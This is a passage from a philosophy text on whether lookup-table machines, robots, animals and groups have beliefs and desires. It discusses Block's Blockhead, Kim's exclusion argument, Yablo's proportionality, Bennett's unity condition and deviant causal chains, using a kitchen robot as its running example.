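Their explanation begins with rationality. Believing that the Earth is flat is irrational for someone who has had the usual schooling and believes the usual things about ships and satellites, but it isn't irrational in itself. Thinking is a process in which later thoughts develop out of earlier ones and out of experience. If a brain scientist used a probe to give someone the crucial idea for a famous proof, the idea would not show that person's intelligence, however good the proof was.

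At any moment, one node of the tree is active. It lists the possible inputs and, for each, a response and the next node to go to. The conversation so far determines which node is active but doesn't affect what the node contains, because the programmers wrote that before the conversation began. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects which page the cook turns to, but not what is printed there.

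Suppose somebody tells a woman that the corner shop now shuts at six. She acquires one belief, which can affect what she says about milk, when she leaves work, and whether she offers to pick up a parcel. If somebody tells the table machine the same thing, it moves to a branch where the programmers have written suitable answers to everything that might come up later. A smudge that turns "six" into "seven" in one entry will make one answer wrong and leave the rest correct, whereas if the woman misremembers the closing time, she will tend to get it wrong whenever it matters.

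This also affects the desire test. When the owner reset the kitchen robot to want cutlery in the sink, that one change redirected everything it did with spoons and forks. A robot that ran on a lookup table would have no such setting. To give it the new desire, an engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries, and stopping halfway would leave a robot that took spoons to the sink after some histories and to the bin after others.

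Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that the Blockhead does not threaten their own theory, commonsense functionalism. Ordinary people already assume that beliefs develop from other beliefs, so the roles the theory assigns to beliefs include this development. The example refutes only theories on which the connection between inputs and outputs is all that matters.

### A table that rewrites itself

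It is easy to build a table whose later pages do depend on its earlier ones. Suppose only one page exists at a time, and it contains, in tiny print, the text of every page that might follow. When the judge types something, the machine copies out the matching page and burns the old one. The content of each page then comes from the page before, and if somebody had altered the old page, the new one would have been different too. But the machine gives the same answers as before, and the copying doesn't seem to bring it any closer to thinking.

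Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can reject this machine, because they want thoughts to depend on earlier thoughts "in rich and complex ways", and copying is neither rich nor complex. But given this machine, "the programmers wrote it in advance" is not quite the right objection.

A different machine keeps a page of notes. When someone tells it that the shop shuts at six, it changes one line, and its general rules use that line whenever a question depends on closing times. This machine rewrites much less of itself than the copier does, but the changed line, combined with the other notes, can affect thousands of later replies. Ten yes-or-no notes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the table needs separate branches to handle them all. Chalmers made a similar distinction in his reply to Putnam when he required a system's state to have separate parts that interact.

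It is much less obvious that the machine with the notes has no beliefs. Its note about the shop does most of what a belief is supposed to do, because it comes from what the machine was told, lasts until something corrects it, and guides whatever the machine does about milk.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say something similar about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. They call the man Tex, and they let the book change in response to what comes in, "even if only by leaving different pages open". They deny that the room understands Chinese when it only exchanges text, because nothing in it can respond to the things the words stand for. But if the room controls a robot that walks around Hong Kong, they accept that the whole system, which they call Lin, understands Chinese, although Tex doesn't.

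The set of open pages seems a lot like the active node. If Lin has beliefs and Jones's twin has none, the difference must lie in how the book's rules use the open pages. Perhaps each open page records a separate fact, and the rules combine these facts to determine what Lin does. If each arrangement of pages merely pointed to a prewritten answer, Lin would be a Blockhead, despite Tex's involvement.

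### The Martian marionette

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer contains a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given each possible past and each present stimulus. Peacocke calls the creature "The Body". He says "it is just a Martian marionette" and denies that it has any beliefs or desires. Byrne discusses the case in a footnote to his paper on interpretivism.

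Byrne thinks that Mars is a distraction. If it mattered whether the Martians had thoughts and plans of their own, an interpreter would have to find out whether they did, and they might turn out to be marionettes of the Venusians, who might be marionettes of the Plutonians. Byrne prefers to leave the Martians out, and argues that our considered opinion about The Body's mental life ought to stay the same if we shrank the computer and put it inside The Body's skull.

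He seems to be right about the distance. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes the reverse operation, in which surgeons move a person's brain to a vat and replace each severed nerve with a radio link, so that the same signals pass between brain and body as before. When this person decides to raise an arm, the arm goes up, and it would be strange to say the decision was no longer theirs just because the signal had further to travel.

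| | Controller in the skull | Controller far away |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | An ordinary person | A person whose brain works by radio |
| Lookup table | Jones's twin | Peacocke's Body |

Whether a creature has beliefs may depend on its row in the table, but not on its column. Byrne calls Peacocke's verdict debatable, and his own argument is consistent with both creatures in the bottom row having beliefs or with neither having them.

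But the word "marionette" also suggests a puppeteer. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner drives it with a joystick while watching its camera feed. The robot passes every version of the counterfactual test because the owner adjusts to each change, but it is the owner who wants the spoon picked up. Shrinking the owner and hiding them in the casing wouldn't change this. Block recalls a notorious old "machine" with a small person inside who listened to the questions and answered them.

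### Organised within itself

Pettit changed his mind about cases like these. In 2009 he thought that requiring a system to be responsive to its circumstances was enough to exclude any system that somebody had rigged to look like an agent. By 2014 he required both that the pattern of behaviour survive changes of context and that the system be organised internally to produce it.

The earlier view is right about simple rigging, since a robot prepared for fifty situations will fail in the fifty-first. But a robot run by a table that covers every situation won't fail this way, and neither will one whose owner steers it with a joystick and deals with new situations as they come up. Both systems are as responsive as anyone could ask, so the later requirement rules out cases that the earlier one allows.

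It excludes the joystick robot, since the organisation that gets the spoon into the bin is mostly in the owner. Whether it excludes the table is less clear. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson stress that Jones's twin is not a puppet, because the connection between its inputs and its behaviour depends on what is inside it. If "organised within itself" only means that the causes are inside the skin, the twin qualifies. To exclude it, Pettit would have to specify the kind of organisation he wants. One natural requirement is that the system can revise its representations one at a time and use them for many purposes.

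Pettit also can't exclude every system that has thinkers for parts, because he counts companies and churches as agents. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can't either, since Tex is part of Lin. But Tex doesn't choose where Lin goes. When Lin's body enters Kowloon, she believes that she is entering Kowloon, while Tex, in a laboratory in Dallas, may never have heard of the place. He wants to follow the rules in the book, and that desire would explain his part equally well if following them had taken Lin somewhere else. The owner with the joystick, by contrast, steers towards the spoon because they want it off the floor.

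The same distinction applies to groups. A company that does only what its founder orders, for the founder's own reasons, and whose staff would obey any order, is very like the joystick robot. A housing cooperative that works out what to do about its roof from its members' votes may reach a decision that none of them would have reached alone, so we can't trace that decision to one person's beliefs and desires. Most real organisations fall in between, with a chief executive who mostly follows the procedures but sometimes ignores them.

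### The case for going by behaviour

In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays about Block's work, Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar call the lookup table "a decisive refutation" of the definition Block was attacking. They think it also defeats any theory on which two creatures with the same dispositions to behave must have the same psychology, and that these theories probably include Dennett's and Davidson's theories of belief. People who share Dennett's outlook have several replies.

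Block reports that Dennett, after hearing an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, wanted to add a condition to the definition: sensible replies show intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this gives up a purely behavioural definition, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not count as intelligent, because human brains may only delay it long enough to be useful. But if delaying it is enough, some compact version of the table might count as intelligent too.

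Block is right that Dennett's amendment gives up the principle, but it doesn't give up much. Something the size of a head that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything hasn't stored 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. It must make up most of its replies as it goes along, and it can only do that in so small a space by reusing the same stored information. So in any universe like ours, good behaviour over a wide enough range is excellent evidence of the organisation that the table lacks. Dennett said much the same about the thermostat, whose insides would have to become more complex as it took on more jobs.

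Block describes other machines that escape the amendment. One predicts what a person would do by computing the path of every particle in that person's body, and then makes a robot do it. Continuing for another hour means solving the same equations again, so it need not cause a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks this machine only mimics thinking, but admits he doesn't have room to argue for this properly. Unlike the table, the machine has to calculate how each remark affects everything that comes later, and something in those calculations may well deserve to be called a belief.

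In Pelczar's version of the Blockhead, a computer replaces a person's brain and looks up each sensory input in a huge collection of spreadsheets. He holds that this Blockhead has the same beliefs and desires as the person it replaced, though he treats consciousness separately. He argues that our beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for our behaving like believers, and that this is the way our brains turn inputs into outputs. He also argues that evolution selected brains for what they made bodies do, and selected their wiring only as a means to that end. He acknowledges that an opponent can reply that thinking is one particular means to that end, so his arguments depend on whether anyone can give a good reason to care about the wiring.

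He doesn't think that inefficiency is such a reason. Mammals regulate their body temperature, even though they use more energy to do it than lizards. By the same reasoning, the Blockhead may be a wasteful thinker. This argument works if "thinking", like "regulating temperature", describes a result. But other words, such as "navigating", describe a way of getting a result. A train reaches the station as reliably as a driver with a good map, but it isn't navigating. We often cite people's beliefs to explain how they arrived at the right answer, which suggests that "believing" is more like "navigating".

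Pelczar also replies to the complaint that the programmers wrote everything in advance. He imagines that before he was born, a demon wrote down in a notebook every state his brain could be in and how it would respond to each input. The notebook obviously wouldn't stop him from thinking. He then imagines that his brain can't move itself from one state to the next, so the demon does it by finding the right page and putting the brain into the state described there. Some early modern philosophers thought that God caused everything in roughly this way, and even if they were wrong, their view didn't imply that nobody had beliefs.

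Pelczar's example is a good reply to anyone who objects to the writing itself or to the use of a go-between. But the demon's pages describe a brain, which has separate memories that bear on many different things. If the demon changed the memory of when the shop shuts and kept applying the same laws, a range of later behaviour would change. The Blockhead's spreadsheets contain no such memory, so the example doesn't answer the objection about the shop.

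Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends the table in another way. He insists that the table be exhaustive and that nobody create it by having thinking beings act out all the possible responses. He also maintains that, for all we know, cognitive scientists will one day write a program that models the human mind, at least apart from its conscious feelings. Another program could then convert the model into a table automatically. Programmers often make software faster by working out answers beforehand and storing them, and they don't usually suppose that this changes what the software is doing. McDermott concludes that if we would credit the original program with beliefs, we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table has them too.

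An opponent could say that working out the entries means running the model, so the thinking took place while the table was being made. But if the conversion is gradual, the opponent should also be able to say what is lost along the way. The note about the shop suggests that it is a shared record. At the start, one record of the closing time is used to answer every question about milk, parcels and leaving work. Each round of conversion replaces some uses of that record with finished answers until there is no record left to consult, though there may be no exact moment at which the belief disappears.

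## Whether beliefs and desires are what make the difference

Even a system that plainly has beliefs and desires can act in a way that fits them for an unrelated reason. Suppose the kitchen robot's camera has correctly located a spoon beside the stove, and the robot is set to clear the floor. But a fault has disconnected these states from the wheels, which are replaying yesterday's trip. That trip also ended beside the stove. The robot has a belief and a desire that fit its arrival at the spoon, but neither helped cause it.

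### Acting for a reason

Davidson found the same gap in explanations of what people do. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he considers a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise would do it. All of this could be true even if the man exercises only because he enjoys it. Davidson asks what we add when we say that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight.

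Davidson answered that the reason causes the action. He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. *Reasons, actions, and the will* describes a consensus at the time that reasons could not be causes of anything, and credits Davidson with demolishing it.

Many of Davidson's opponents, influenced by Wittgenstein's later work, held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. The philosopher A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. On Melden's account, we understand the movement once we know that the driver is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how to do it. Davidson replied that this tells us the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

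Fitting a pattern is also too easy, because a description can be made up to fit the behaviour. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, gives the example of a hollow tin-foil man whom somebody moves about with magnets from a rooftop.

Davidson's argument is strongest when someone has two reasons and acts on only one. He describes someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would be a reason to use the poison, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one led to the act. If reasons are causes, that mistake is about which desire caused the act. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that to explain such cases Davidson has to say that one desire was stronger, and that people who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. But they would then have to explain what a desire's strength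 is, if it isn't a tendency to bring about action.

Davidson did not think causation was enough, since beliefs and desires can give someone a reason for an act and still cause it in the wrong way.

### The soprano's words

A single event has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to its effects. Davidson imagines that Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but being reported on page 5 made no difference to what it caused.

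The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect", as he wrote in a 1988 book quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*. The glass would also have broken if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume. A property is causally relevant to an effect when the effect happens because the cause has that property. The pitch of the note is therefore causally relevant to the breaking of the glass, but its meaning is not.

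Beliefs might be like the soprano's words. When the robot drives to the stove, a pattern of charge on a chip switches on the motors. The pattern is also the belief that there is a spoon beside the stove, but the motors respond only to voltage, and the same voltage would have turned the wheels whatever the pattern was about. If so, a belief caused the trip, as Davidson requires, but what the belief was about made no difference.

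Lalor (1997) discusses a similar comparison with money in *It Is What You Think*. A shop accepts a genuine twenty-dollar bill because of how it looks, and a good forgery would buy the same groceries. Colin Allen replies that forgeries work only because most bills are genuine, so genuineness matters to what any bill can buy. Similarly, a few brain states might have their usual effects without their usual content, but not all of them could.

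Lalor thinks this concedes too much. He imagines Thrifty Theo, who wants briquets for his grill but doesn't know what they are made of. Theo finds a dealer in the phone book and buys what the dealer sells him. In a community that used the word "briquets" for something else, Theo would have wanted that other substance and come home with it, even with everything in his head the same. So what his desire is about makes a difference to what he buys. This is a good answer if we want to explain why Theo buys briquets, but it is less helpful for explaining why his fingers turned the pages of the phone book, since they would have moved in the same way in either community. Dretske's own answer was that content explains how a state came to control behaviour, which requires a theory of where content comes from.

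### The exclusion argument

The soprano only raises a suspicion about beliefs. Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that would confirm it, and it applies to any mental property that is not itself a physical property. For the robot, it goes like this:

1. Being the belief that there is a spoon beside the stove is not the same property as being charge pattern A, because other physical states could realize the same belief.
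2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The turning of the wheels is a physical effect, and charge pattern A, with the rest of the circuit, was sufficient for it.
3. If one property of a cause is sufficient for an effect, no other property is causally relevant to it, unless the effect is overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets arrive together and either would have killed.
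4. Behaviour is not regularly overdetermined in this way.
5. Therefore, being that belief is not causally relevant to the turning of the wheels.

The argument for a person is the same, with a pattern of neurons in place of the charge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives this as the main support for premise 2: physicists have explained a great many physical events without ever needing a distinctively mental cause, so they are unlikely to need one for the events they haven't yet explained. Lynne Rudder Baker replies that if this premise conflicts with our everyday and scientific explanations, we should give up the premise. She thinks those explanations have a better record than any abstract principle about causes.

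Kim called systematic overdetermination "absurd". It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two independent processes led to the same movement every time anyone did anything. But a belief and its realizer are not independent in the way two marksmen are. Anything that has the realizer, suitably connected, also has the belief, so it is no coincidence that they occur together. This weakens the case for premise 4, or at least for treating the two properties as rivals in premise 3.

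*Content and causation* lists the three options that the argument seems to leave: thoughts have no physical effects, they are identical with something physical, or our actions are all overdetermined. Kim preferred to reject premise 1, at least for beliefs and desires, and to identify the belief in each kind of system with whatever realizes it there. The drawback is that a person and a robot who both believe there is a spoon beside the stove may share no single causally relevant property.

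The argument also applies to much more than the mind. When a hurricane destroys a house, the exact arrangement of its air and water molecules is sufficient for the damage. Being a hurricane is a different property from having that exact arrangement, so if Kim is right, it seems that the house doesn't fall down because the storm is a hurricane. Most of his critics have therefore looked for a sense in which a general property can matter to an effect even though a more specific one is sufficient for it.

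### What would have happened without the belief

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed a counterfactual test in 1987. Roughly, a property of a cause is relevant to an effect if the effect would not have occurred had the cause lacked that property. If the soprano's note had lacked its meaning, the glass would still have broken, so the meaning is irrelevant. If the robot's state had not been the belief that there was a spoon beside the stove, the robot would not have gone there, so the fact that the state was that belief is relevant, even though charge pattern A was also sufficient.

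But a property can pass this test just by accompanying the property that explains the effect. Suppose the soprano's note is the highest anyone has sung in that opera house, and the glass breaks only at that exact pitch. If the note hadn't been a record, it would have been lower, and the glass would have survived. But the glass broke because of the note's pitch, not because the note was a record. If a visiting singer had reached a higher note the year before, the soprano's note would still have broken the glass without setting a record. Sayre-McCord also doubts that passing the test is enough to show that a property explains anything.

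Jackson and Pettit's account, which they called program explanation, requires more. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, particular molecules strike the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature doesn't strike anything, but at that temperature some molecules are almost certain to be moving fast enough, and if the ones that broke the glass had missed, others would have cracked it soon afterwards. The temperature "programs" for the cracking, as a computer program ensures that some electrical process or other will produce the right output without itself moving any electrons.

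On this account, the robot's belief ensures that some physical state will send the wheels towards the stove. The note's being a record doesn't similarly ensure that the glass breaks, because a still higher note would also have been a record but wouldn't have broken it. Program explanations also contain information that the physical details leave out. Someone who knows the path of every molecule knows why the flask cracked when it did, but may not know that it would have cracked even if the molecules hadn't taken exactly those paths.

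The usual objection is that Jackson and Pettit accept Kim's conclusion and only make it sound better. They agree that the physical state alone produces the behaviour and that the belief merely guarantees that some such state is present. They can reply that explaining is different from producing, and that we wanted beliefs to explain. They can also point out that molecules may be no better off than beliefs. If still smaller things fix a molecule's momentum, the same reasoning would deprive the molecule of any power to crack the flask, and so on down to the lowest level of physics, if there is one.

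### The pigeon and the red target

Stephen Yablo thought that the more general property could be the better candidate for a cause. In his 1992 example, a trainer has taught a pigeon, Sophie, to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Her pecking depends on the target's being red, since she would also have pecked at a crimson target but not at a green one. Saying that she pecked because it was scarlet is too specific, as it suggests that she might not have pecked at another shade of red.

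Yablo calls this proportionality, meaning that a cause should include enough to bring about its effect and leave out anything that made no difference. *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two claims Yablo makes about Sophie. The weaker claim is that "red" accounts for her pecking better than "scarlet" does. The stronger claim is that redness caused the pecking and scarletness did not.

Yablo suggested that a mental property is related to its physical realizer as being red is related to being scarlet. Scarlet is a way of being red, so although the target's being scarlet guaranteed that Sophie would peck, its being red was still relevant. Similarly, charge pattern A would be one way of having the belief about the spoon, and premise 3 would be false, because a sufficient property need not exclude a more general one that it includes. The belief would also be a more proportional cause of the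 robot's trip than the charge pattern, provided the robot would have made the same trip with the belief stored differently.

It is doubtful that beliefs are related to their physical realizers as red is to scarlet. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, different ways of having the same general property must exclude one another, just as a surface cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over. But physical realizers can occur together. For example, an engineer could make the robot store the spoon's position in two formats on two chips, so that it had the same belief in two ways at once. *Determination and mental causation* argues that the relation also fails to hold on two common accounts of the mind, one that identifies each particular mental state with a physical state and one that treats mental states as dispositions.

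These objections undermine Yablo's explanation of why beliefs and realizers don't compete, but not proportionality itself. The stronger of his two claims about Sophie has a separate problem, because if she was looking at a scarlet target, it is odd to deny that its being scarlet had any part in making her peck. It seems better to say that an explanation citing scarlet is flawed because it describes a cause in needless detail.

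### When the belief excludes the realizer

In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into an argument against Kim's third premise. They count a property as a cause if it makes a difference, which takes two counterfactuals:

If the property were present, the effect would occur.

If the property were absent, the effect would not occur.

The robot's belief meets both conditions. Charge pattern A meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on what would have replaced it.

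| If charge pattern A had been absent | Would the robot have gone to the stove? | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would have had the same belief in pattern B | Yes | The belief, but not pattern A |
| The robot would have had no belief about the spoon | No | Both the belief and pattern A |

In the first row, the belief excludes its realizer, the reverse of what Kim feared. In the second, neither excludes the other. Which row applies depends on how the robot works, so on this view nobody can decide by philosophical argument alone whether physical causes exclude mental ones. For people, the first row is at least plausible, because the exact state of a brain is never the same twice and small variations rarely change what the person does.

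Kim could reply that he was talking about what produces the movement of the wheels, not what makes a difference to it. Current from the chip surely had a part in producing the movement, he could say, and a theory that sometimes denies this is about something else. Idle devices are another problem for the second counterfactual. Claudius's device would have made Laertes stab Hamlet whatever Laertes believed, so by this test Laertes's belief made no difference, though he plainly acted on it.

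We can accept Kim's point about production and still distinguish an agent from a system that fits a description by accident. Unlike the coin-tossing machine, the robot has a state, however realized, that would take it to one place if the spoon were there and to the window if the spoon were there instead. Having that state is enough for the robot's belief to explain the trip and support predictions about other trips, whether or not we also say that the belief, as such, produced the movement.

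### One mechanism or many

A thermostat also has a state that varies with its surroundings and controls what it does, so if we deny that it has beliefs, we need a further reason. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, finds one by comparing two explanations of the same behaviour. The first is that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and does what it thinks will keep it there. The second is that its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second explanation covers every case that the first does, without mentioning a goal, and Bennett concludes that the first is false.

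He calls his requirement the unity condition. Talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalization covers. A mechanical generalization links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, though each may vary along a few dimensions. When a chameleon shoots out its tongue at a fly, we might suppose that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, we are likely to think that the mechanism is all there was to it.

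An animal that hunts rabbits, by contrast, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. These occasions have no movement or sensation in common, but on each one the animal has evidence that some action will get it a rabbit, and takes that action. Someone who describes it as wanting rabbits can predict that it will go after the next one somehow, while someone who considers each mechanism separately would miss the pattern.

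Bennett uses the same reasoning to choose between rival belief-desire descriptions. When a monkey gives a leopard alarm, it may want the other monkeys to believe there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To justify the first, more sophisticated description, we would have to find that the occasions on which the monkey calls have no pattern unless we suppose it is trying to affect what the others believe. He doubts we will ever find this in a nonhuman animal.

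Davidson worried that on this view an animal could lose its beliefs when a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett answers that it depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, Bennett is content to say that it isn't trying to catch them. But if it responds to many different clues with the same movement, it satisfies the condition.

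The simplest version of the kitchen robot drives to whatever dark patch its camera shows and closes its gripper there. It doesn't qualify for a belief-desire description, because one rule with a few adjustable values covers everything it does. Such a description is much better justified for a robot that drives around chairs, waits for people to move and picks up a wet cloth differently from a spoon. Bennett accepts that many cases will fall in between, where belief-desire talk is "permissible but not very good".

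The condition seems too strict for some simple animals. Baerends's digger wasps match their deliveries to each nest, which, taken by itself, might count as one mechanism with a few adjustable values. But the wasps store information for later use, and that seems at least as good a sign of belief as having several ways to move.

Many mechanisms can serve one goal by coincidence. Bennett imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. These happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments use a ward system, but that gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, a freak mutation might have given an animal dozens of unconnected mechanisms that all lead to food. Having seen ten of them, we would have no reason to predict an eleventh.

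To rule this out, Bennett asks for an explanation of why the mechanisms serve the same goal. Natural selection can provide one, if earlier animals kept these mechanisms because they led to food. So can a designer who had that goal in mind, or learning. An animal that drops methods that stop working and adopts new ones that work will probably find further ways to get what it wants, even if it was born with its first few methods by chance.

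A lookup table with a designer passes both tests, since it responds to endlessly varied inputs and its programmers gave it every entry for the same purpose. But Bennett never claimed his conditions were sufficient. He suggests that in a real thinker, the internal processes that lead from different inputs to different acts may have to overlap, as they do in the machine that keeps notes but not in the table.

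### Changing the parts

Pettit's condition of variable realization requires an agent's behaviour to keep its purposive pattern even if different parts, or parts arranged differently, come to produce it. For example, a company can replace its whole staff and go on selling furniture, and a person can relearn how to speak after a stroke.

How demanding this condition is depends on whether the same system has to survive the change. If it is enough that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern, the thermostat passes easily. One model uses a metal strip that bends in the heat, another uses a chip, and both keep the room at 68 degrees. Almost anything with a function, including a mousetrap, would pass in this sense.

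Suppose instead that the system itself has to keep the pattern going when its parts change. The thermostat fails this test, since nothing in it will take over if the metal strip snaps. But a chess computer may also stop working when one chip burns out, and a small animal with few neurons to spare may not recover from an injury that a person would recover from. It would also be strange if adding a backup processor turned a robot into an agent.

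Pettit's condition is more useful as a test of an explanation. If the pattern would survive a change of parts, someone who knows only the parts doesn't know why the pattern is there, and a description in terms of goals may explain it. This is close to what List and Menzies say about beliefs and realizers. But thermostats meet this condition as well as people, so Pettit also needs his other condition, that the pattern survive changes in the system's circumstances. A thermostat fails this second condition because, if the wire to the boiler is broken, it still responds to cold by closing a switch and has no other way to warm the room.

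Bennett's condition and Pettit's can give opposite results. An animal whose many ways of getting food all depended on one irreplaceable nerve would satisfy Bennett's condition but fail the stricter version of Pettit's. A thermostat with three spare sensors would fail Bennett's and satisfy the stricter version of Pettit's. Bennett's condition seems more accurate in these cases, because spare parts make a system more durable without increasing what it can think about.

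### Are there psychological laws?

To support predictions about cases that never arise, beliefs and desires apparently have to figure in lawlike regularities. Davidson denied that there were any strict psychological laws, meaning exact and exceptionless ones. Suppose we try to define the belief that there is life on Mars purely in terms of behaviour, starting with a tendency to say "yes" when asked. We would have to add that the person understands English, has heard the question and means to answer it, and each addition brings in another mental state.

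His deeper reason is that we attribute beliefs to people under a standard of rationality, which has no place in physics. We can't assign lengths to objects unless "longer than" is transitive, so that if one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Similarly, Davidson thinks, we can't assign beliefs and desires to people unless we find them largely consistent and reasonable. As we see more of a person's behaviour, we have to be ready to revise the beliefs we attribute to them so as to make the best sense of all of it. If a strict law linked beliefs to brain states, the person's brain state would settle which beliefs we attribute, and we couldn't revise them in this way.

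Davidson also held that every cause and its effect fall under some strict law. He made this consistent with his other views by proposing that each mental event is also a physical event, and falls under a strict law only when we describe it physically. Many critics think this led him into the problem of the soprano. If a decision has its effects because of a physical law, the fact that it is a decision seems to make no difference to those effects, just as the meaning of the soprano's words makes no difference to the effects of her singing.

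But a regularity can be lawlike without being strict. Windows tend to break when rocks hit them, and each window that breaks this way is some reason to expect that the next one will too, although nobody could turn this into an exact law without giving up the words "window" and "rock". Davidson thought most practical knowledge and much of science were like this. So his denial of strict laws is compatible with the rough regularities people rely on to predict one another.

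Jerry Fodor went further and held that these rough regularities are themselves laws, which hold other things being equal. Geologists say that a winding river wears away its outer bank, and they don't withdraw the claim when someone lines a bank with concrete. Fodor argued that a property is causally responsible for an effect if it figures in a causal law of this kind, and that psychologists are as entitled to such laws as geologists are.

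Stephen Schiffer doubted that "other things being equal" means anything definite in claims such as "People who want something do what they think will get it, other things being equal". The claim is trivial if the phrase means "except when they don't", and if the phrase stands for a list of conditions, nobody can supply the list. The conditions would presumably also differ from one realizer to another, since different things stop a brain and a chip from acting on a desire. Schiffer concluded that there are no such psychological laws, but he thought that explanations by beliefs and desires don't need them.

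In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to give the qualification some content. They proposed that anyone who asserts such a law is committed to there being, for each exception, an interfering factor that explains both the exception and something else. If the robot wants a clear floor, sees the spoon and doesn't move, a flat battery is an acceptable explanation because it also explains why the lights on the robot's casing are off. If no such factor explained the robot's failure to move, that failure would count against the law.

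Pietroski and Rey's condition rules out the emptiest excuses for a law's exceptions, but John Earman and John Roberts pointed out that it allows some absurd laws, such as "All spheres conduct electricity, other things being equal." Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains the failure and many other things about the sphere. The law therefore meets the condition, even though being a sphere has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey need to add that the first property helps bring about the second, but whether beliefs help bring about behaviour was the original question.

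### A law or a definition?

The sentence "People do what they believe will get them what they want" may have a different defect, namely that it is true because of what its words mean. Someone who supposedly wanted something, and had every opportunity to pursue it and no competing desire, but never did, would not count as wanting it. If the sentence is true because of its meaning, we learn no more about the world from it than from "bachelors are unmarried".

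Davidson came to a similar view after about three years of experiments on choice, some of them with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. Decision theory requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. When a subject's choices seemed to break this rule, there was always another explanation. Perhaps the subject did not see B offered with A as the same option as B offered with C. An experimenter could make the theory testable by fixing in advance what counted as a preference and as the same option, but then the theory turned out to be false.

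Carl Hempel thought that all explanation relies on laws, and suggested that explanations of action use a law about what rational people do. Davidson replied with the example of Dora, who wants a ride on a fairground wheel. If "rational" describes a character trait, the law won't cover every action done for a reason, because irrational people act for reasons too. If "rational" means only that Dora's desire and belief led to her action on this occasion, the law is merely part of what we mean by calling the action rational.

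Some philosophers had concluded, more radically, that if wanting and acting are connected by definition, wanting can't cause acting. They followed Hume in holding that causes and effects are only contingently connected. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it is true by definition that whatever caused the fire caused the fire, and yet something did cause it. Sayre-McCord argues that when we pick out a state by its functional role, we should expect it to be connected with its effects both by definition and causally. For example, it is true by definition that soluble sugar will dissolve in water, other things being equal, but not that the white powder in a particular jar is soluble.

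Davidson says much the same about Dora. When we explain her ride, the facts we learn about the world are that she had that desire and that belief. If she wanted a ride, then while the desire lasted she would have tended to do whatever she thought would get her one, such as joining a queue or borrowing a coin. He remarks that on this view we all know an enormous number of highly particular laws, some true of one person for a few moments. They are a poor basis for a science of psychology. But an observer who says that the kitchen robot wants a clear floor needs only a regularity of this kind, and can move the spoon to find out whether the robot has it.

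## Actions caused by beliefs and desires in the wrong way

A person's beliefs and desires can cause exactly the behaviour they give a reason for, and the match can still be accidental. Davidson gave the best-known example in 1973, ten years after arguing that reasons are causes. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused him to loosen it, but he never chose to, and he didn't do it intentionally.

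Roderick Chisholm had published a similar case in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. On his way to do it, he is so agitated by his plan that he drives badly and runs over someone he doesn't realise is his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, and his desire led to his uncle's death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

Philosophers call this kind of route from attitudes to behaviour a deviant causal chain. The coin-tossing machine had no beliefs about the spoon, so its arrival there could easily be an accident. But the climber and the nephew have all the beliefs and desires that the descriptions give them, and those states help cause their behaviour. So beliefs and desires can cause a piece of behaviour and make it reasonable without governing it.

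Requiring an intention as well doesn't help. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber might decide to let go and then lose control of his hands because the decision horrifies him.

### Before and after the movement

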